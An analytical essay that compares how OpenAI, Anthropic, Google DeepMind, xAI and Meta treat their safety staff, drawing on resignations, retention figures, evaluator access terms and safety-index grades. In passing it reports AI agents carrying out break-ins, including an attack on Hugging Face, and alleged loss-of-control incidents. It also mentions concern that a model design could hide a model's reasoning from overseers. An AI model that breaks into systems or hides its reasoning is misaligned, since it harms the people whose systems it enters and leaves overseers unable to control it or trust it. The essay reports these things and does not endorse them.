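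In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the choice of assessors was good and was glad the work was happening at all. But he judged that the terms fell well short of Altman's pledge, and noted that none of the four assessments would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. All three fired researchers made a similar complaint in November, saying the arrangement made it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wanted.

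In their October letter, the three fired employees feared that OpenAI would use their firing as an excuse to give outsiders less access. The November terms look like what they feared, but the firing probably wasn't the cause. Balesni recalls that in the week he left, external auditors were already negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all when Altman had already made a public promise, and nobody had a good answer. So OpenAI was bargaining for narrower terms before all three had left, or within days of their leaving.

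California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in the same week as the November announcement, may produce more evidence about the dismissals. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged 80 loss-of-control incidents and an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. If the treatment of people who raised concerns becomes part of the case, OpenAI may have to produce the records it has so far kept private.

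Anthropic's terms are less generous than a comparison with OpenAI's suggests. They apply only to METR. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers do narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The terms also exclude model architecture, the subject that Balesni and Korbak were worried about. An Anthropic researcher who feared that a new design would hide a model's reasoning could show METR that the model's chains of thought were becoming less informative, but she couldn't explain the design responsible. She would at least know beforehand that explaining it could get her fired.

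## What departures and comparisons between developers can show

People outside AI companies mostly hear about safety staff when one of them leaves and says why. After Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, El Observador listed twelve public exits over safety or related worries, starting with Benjamin Mann's move to co-found Anthropic. Ten had left OpenAI and two had left Anthropic, while none had left Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. A lack of public exits doesn't show that a company is a good place to do safety work, since almost nobody believes xAI is one of the best in the industry.

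### Why a list of resignations is weak evidence

Suppose ten safety researchers resign in one year from each of two hypothetical companies. The headlines would look the same, even if one company lost 25% of its 40 safety researchers and the other lost 5% of its 200.

The percentages can also mislead unless they are compared with attrition among other staff. If 30% of the first company's other employees also left that year, its safety team kept people slightly better than the rest of the company. If only 2% of the second company's other employees left, its safety staff quit at more than twice the rate of their colleagues, and something may be wrong there despite the low figure. As a rough benchmark, the *State of Talent Report* (2026) from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, puts attrition among engineers at twelve large technology companies at about 9%. At that rate, a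 team of 100 would lose nine people a year even if everyone treated it well.

Journalists also have more reason to cover a researcher who warns of extinction than an engineer who leaves for personal reasons. Once the warnings become a story, journalists add other departures to it. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) grouped Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic with that of Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI over its advertising plans, and those of two xAI co-founders, for whom it gave no individual reasons. El Observador was more careful, setting apart Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, who didn't publicly attribute their departures to safety concerns, and leaving out people whom OpenAI had fired. But it still counted Caitlin Kalinowski, who ran hardware and robotics at OpenAI and left over a Pentagon contract.

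A developer that hires people for their fear of AI will lose some of them because of it. OpenAI and Anthropic have recruited such people for years, while a company that never hired any would not see them resign in protest. Many worried people also stay. El Observador reports that 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed the *Pacing the Frontier* petition in July 2026, more than 100 times the number of people on its list of departures.

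Lists of exits also miss people who lose influence without leaving. When OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry from Preparedness to research on reasoning, he stayed at the company and so did not appear on these lists. Yet a former senior employee told the newsletter Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all." The staff on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee are a very small group, but their starting number is known. There were five when the board created the committee in May 2024. Eleven months later, by Obsolete's account, only two of them still had the same or similar roles.

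### The counts that exist

The best-known count of safety departures comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reports his estimate that about 30 people at the company had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. Nearly half had left, most of them within a few months. Kokotajlo thought they had not coordinated and were "individually giving up."

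This is one person's estimate, and he had left OpenAI in April. It depends on whom he counted as working on AGI safety rather than the safety of current products, and he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons for leaving. But Goldman named ten people who had gone, which would cover most of the 14 missing, and OpenAI didn't dispute the number in its reply. The conclusion also holds if the estimate is somewhat off. If 16 people remained, the loss was 36% from an original 25 and 54% from an original 35. Even the lower figure is far above ordinary attrition for engineers.

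Obsolete's *End of an Era* later gave a higher figure, "more than half." The same article more usefully reports that OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to 1,700 nearly a year later. Kokotajlo's 30 people would have been about 4% of the smaller company and, had they all stayed, under 2% of the larger one, so growth alone would have halved their share. With the departures, it fell to about 1%, not counting any new safety staff OpenAI hired.

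Two sets of data cover whole companies. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives SignalFire's 2025 figures for the share of employees hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still at the company two years later. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. Zeki compared how many people each company hired with how many left.

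| Company | Still there after two years | Annual loss this implies | Hires per departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 (2025) |

The annual losses are calculated from SignalFire's figures on the assumption that people left at a steady rate. OpenAI's 18% is the nearest thing to a comparison group for Kokotajlo's estimate. Comparing the two suggests that OpenAI's long-term safety staff left much faster in 2024 than its employees in general, though the figures cover different people and partly different years.

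Hires per departure mostly reflects growth. A company of 100 that loses ten people and doubles in size has to hire 110, or 11 per departure. If it loses the same number but grows by only 10%, it hires 20, or two per departure. Nolan reports that research and engineering staff grew by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at Google DeepMind, so a large part of Anthropic's lead in the last column would exist even if its employees were no happier than anyone else's. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) praised Meta for gaining two engineers for each one it lost, a few months after SignalFire ranked Meta last of the four for retention. Semafor also noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were too young and small for anyone to judge their retention easily.

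Neither set of data separates safety staff from everyone else. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked developers in 2026 how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but gave no numbers. These companies could show how fast their safety staff leave by publishing just two figures a year.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic

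Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI, according to SignalFire data reported in Fortune (2025). The ratio for Google DeepMind was almost 11 to 1. No comparable ratio exists for safety staff. The evidence for them is a few moves by well-known people, such as Jan Leike and John Schulman (Fortune, 2024).

These moves suggest that a leader's stated belief isn't enough to secure a safety team's standing. Altman and Amodei had both signed the extinction statement, so a researcher couldn't have used it to choose between their companies. Leike presumably saw some other difference, perhaps in resources or in how managers treated his work. He had led a team at OpenAI and knew the company better than any outside rater, so his choice is more informative than most.

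But people also move for money and for interesting colleagues. SignalFire's researchers expected some of the movement to Anthropic because it was "the hot new startup." Among researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year before August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic and 21% to Meta, according to Nolan. Meta would be an odd second choice if fear of catastrophe were driving most of these decisions. Some safety staff also leave Anthropic for other developers, as Dylan Scandinaro did.

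### xAI

xAI's example suggests that a leader's belief in catastrophic risk is not enough to protect safety staff. Musk has warned of catastrophe for years and has the power to make xAI act on it, but its safety team does not appear to be among the strongest in the industry. In April 2026 he testified that the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to profit from it, then acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company (Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026)). He also testified that for-profit status "creates some safety risk." When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether xAI suffered from that risk, he answered "Yes," according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. He had tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's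 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026).

xAI's safety record is poor. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there. xAI had not answered the institute's survey, for the first time since the index began, so a small team may exist that outsiders can't see. But the missing response doesn't easily explain the gaps in xAI's published safety framework. The framework gives nobody clear authority to decide, sets up no body to advise or audit, and has no procedure connecting a dangerous test result to the decision to release a model, so even an excellent safety researcher would have no formal way to get her findings considered.

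One reviewer saw "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, including a lack of data on whether its models can automate AI research. Such data would help show how close a company is to recursive self-improvement, a likely route to the loss of control that Musk says he fears. Reviewers also criticised xAI because people had reportedly used its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexual images of children. Ethics teams work on harms of that kind, and Musk had laid off Twitter's ethics team. In its favour, xAI, unlike OpenAI, Google and Meta, publishes some of the standing instructions that steer its chatbot.

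Nobody has published a count of safety staff leaving xAI, and the departure of two co-founders in February 2026 doesn't tell us how many left. Rosie Campbell testified that xAI probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI, but she made the comparison briefly and from outside xAI.

The case of xAI shows that strong stated belief and a founder's control don't reliably produce a safety team, let alone a secure one. Musk could say that xAI launched in 2023, years after its main competitors, and has less time for tests while it catches up. Anthropic was also once young and behind, but it funded safety research from the start.

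### Meta

Meta provides an opposite case for testing the thesis, since Zuckerberg treats safety as something customers want rather than as protection against extinction. If only his view of the risk mattered, one would expect Meta to have little that resembles a catastrophic-risk team.

Meta nevertheless told the Future of Life Institute that it has one team for preparedness, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and alignment, and another for AI security. It hired outside testers before releasing a Muse model. One of them, Apollo Research, tested for deceptive behaviour and loss of control, which is standard catastrophic-risk work. Meta's framework includes provisions on loss of control, and reviewers praised its threat analysis. They also noticed a change of attitude towards the risks of advanced AI after Meta reshuffled its leadership.

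The safety staff's power is less clear. Reviewers complained that Meta doesn't disclose its danger thresholds and that its framework gives the board no say over releases. Meta also went to arbitration to stop one critic, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, from promoting her memoir, and she faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. She wasn't on a safety team, but a safety researcher at Meta would probably notice what happened to her.

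When Zuckerberg described Meta's delay of Muse in September 2026, he didn't say who had found the problems, what they were, or whether a safety team had asked for the delay. Some of the time may have gone to ordinary security work or to improving the model. But if his account is broadly right, Meta, a sceptic's company, accepted a delay of months, and no comparable delay at Musk's company is publicly known.

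Meta can also wait more easily than most developers. It earns its money from advertising, so a late model would be disappointing but wouldn't threaten its survival. This fits Zuckerberg's argument about commercial incentives, at least for a rich company.

### Google DeepMind

At Google DeepMind, Hassabis and Legg fear catastrophe but never won independence from Google, whose executives can overrule them. Their safety staff have done better than this lack of independence might suggest. DeepMind still publishes safety research and is not publicly known to have broken up a safety team as OpenAI did. It has extended its Frontier Safety Framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and the risks of using models inside the company, and it told the Future of Life Institute that the whole framework was in operation.

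Reviewers couldn't tell, however, which body inside the company can halt a release independently of its executives. They also saw a gap between what Hassabis says in public and how Google behaves politically, and described the company as "largely uncooperative on policy." In April 2025 Obsolete pointed out that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then considered one of the best models available, without a safety report. Google had promised such reports, so either the people responsible for safety didn't insist on one or those with power didn't listen to them.

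Safety researchers at DeepMind also have to publish under stricter rules. Nolan recounts a 2025 Financial Times report that DeepMind had introduced tougher reviews and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI. Staff found it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in products. DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing. The rules don't single out safety research, but much of that research involves finding weaknesses.

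DeepMind's safety staff probably haven't suffered more than its other staff. Google has pushed the laboratory towards Gemini, its family of commercial models, and 13 of the 29 people who wrote the AlphaFold2 paper have left. Even the group behind AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize, has shrunk. If Google's commercial needs can shrink that group, a smaller safety budget wouldn't by itself show that Google dislikes safety work.

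In August 2026 Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over operations. Any protection that depended on Hassabis hearing about a dispute and settling it himself is now weaker. It is too early to see an effect, but the change makes DeepMind a good place to look for one.

### Five developers compared

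| Developer | Leaders' stated belief | Existence and resources | Power to delay | Board support | Security when objecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Strong, since 2015 | Three teams broken up and a fourth disputed; far less compute than outsiders expected | Advisory; findings held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but who decided is unknown | Board removed Altman in 2023 and took him back; committee can halt releases, use unknown | Fired three safety researchers in 2026; motive disputed |
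| Anthropic | Strong | No known break-up; size unknown | One officer must approve decisions; company dropped its pledge to pause but paused some work in 2026 | Trust elects some directors; no known clash with management | No known dismissals for objecting |
| Google DeepMind | Strong from its founders, milder from Google's chief executive | No known break-up; size unknown | Unknown who can halt a release | Google refused independence; support in a dispute unknown | Unknown for safety staff |
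| xAI | Strong | No evidence of a meaningful team | No procedure links test results to releases | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta | Sceptical | Named teams; size unknown | Muse delayed for months, by Zuckerberg's account; safety staff's role unknown | Framework gives the board no say over releases | Unknown for safety staff; enforces a gag on one former director |

OpenAI's row is the fullest and least flattering, partly because its staff have talked to reporters and testified in court. Some of the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic could disappear if Anthropic faced the same questioning.

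### Independent ratings

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest attempt to compare developers. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a survey, with a cutoff of 3 June, and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them. The earlier scores below come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

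| Developer | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Safety framework | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | B− | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C− | D |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | C− | D+ | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D | F | F |

The governance grade is the closest measure of a safety team's standing, because it covers company structure, whistleblower protection and how companies have treated people who complained. Anthropic is well ahead on it. xAI fails, but Meta, whose leader is sceptical of catastrophic AI risk, does not.

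The overall scores are only weak evidence that belief helps, because the index partly rewards belief itself. One of its indicators is whether leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risk, and a whole area concerns existential safety. Leaders who fear catastrophe do run the top three companies, and the French company Mistral, which reviewers called the most dismissive of such risks, came last with 0.33. But xAI is a large exception, and the index covers only nine companies.

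The scores depend heavily on disclosure. The institute can't check what companies claim, and a secretive company with good practices would score badly. Refusing the survey also lowers a company's score, which may explain some of xAI's drop of 0.52. The reviewers used no fixed weights, so a change of 0.03 between editions isn't meaningful, though xAI's drop is harder to dismiss.

The institute isn't neutral about the subject either. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff," according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). This probably makes the grades harsh for all the companies, but it needn't change their order. Musk was an early supporter of the institute, as The American Bazaar notes, so favouritism towards him can hardly explain xAI's F.

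The reviewers judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause. All four did so within a couple of years, though only three have leaders who fear catastrophe. Competition explains this better than their leaders' beliefs do.

### Other explanations for the differences

Fast growth can hide safety teams' loss of standing, because a company can hire more safety researchers every year while they become a smaller share of its staff. It can also make a company look more supportive of its teams than it is. Anthropic has had little need to close teams while its research staff more than doubled each year, and it is unknown how it would treat them if it had to cut back.

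Developers also differ in how much they depend on revenue from AI. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their other businesses, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have to support enormous spending mostly from their models. Based on this difference alone, one would expect safety staff to have an easier time at Google and Meta, so Anthropic's better record on governance is somewhat impressive.

The law increasingly requires some of what these companies might otherwise do out of conviction. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Meta's improvement may owe more to those deadlines than to a change in belief. A published framework was better evidence of belief in 2023, when companies didn't have to write one.

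Safety researchers may also be secure because they are hard to replace. Leike found a similar job at a competitor within weeks, and a company that wants to hire people like him has a reason to keep a respectable safety team whatever its chief executive thinks about catastrophic risk. This would help explain why Meta has one. Demand for these researchers also makes it easy for them to leave, so a high rate of departures can reflect good offers elsewhere and not bad management.

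Incidents complicate any comparison between developers made after the summer of 2026. The index's evidence stops about six weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI and Anthropic then had reasons to pause that a company without a known incident lacked, because their own models had carried out break-ins. xAI has disclosed no comparable break-in, which may mean that its models behaved better, that they were less capable, or that nobody at xAI was looking for one.
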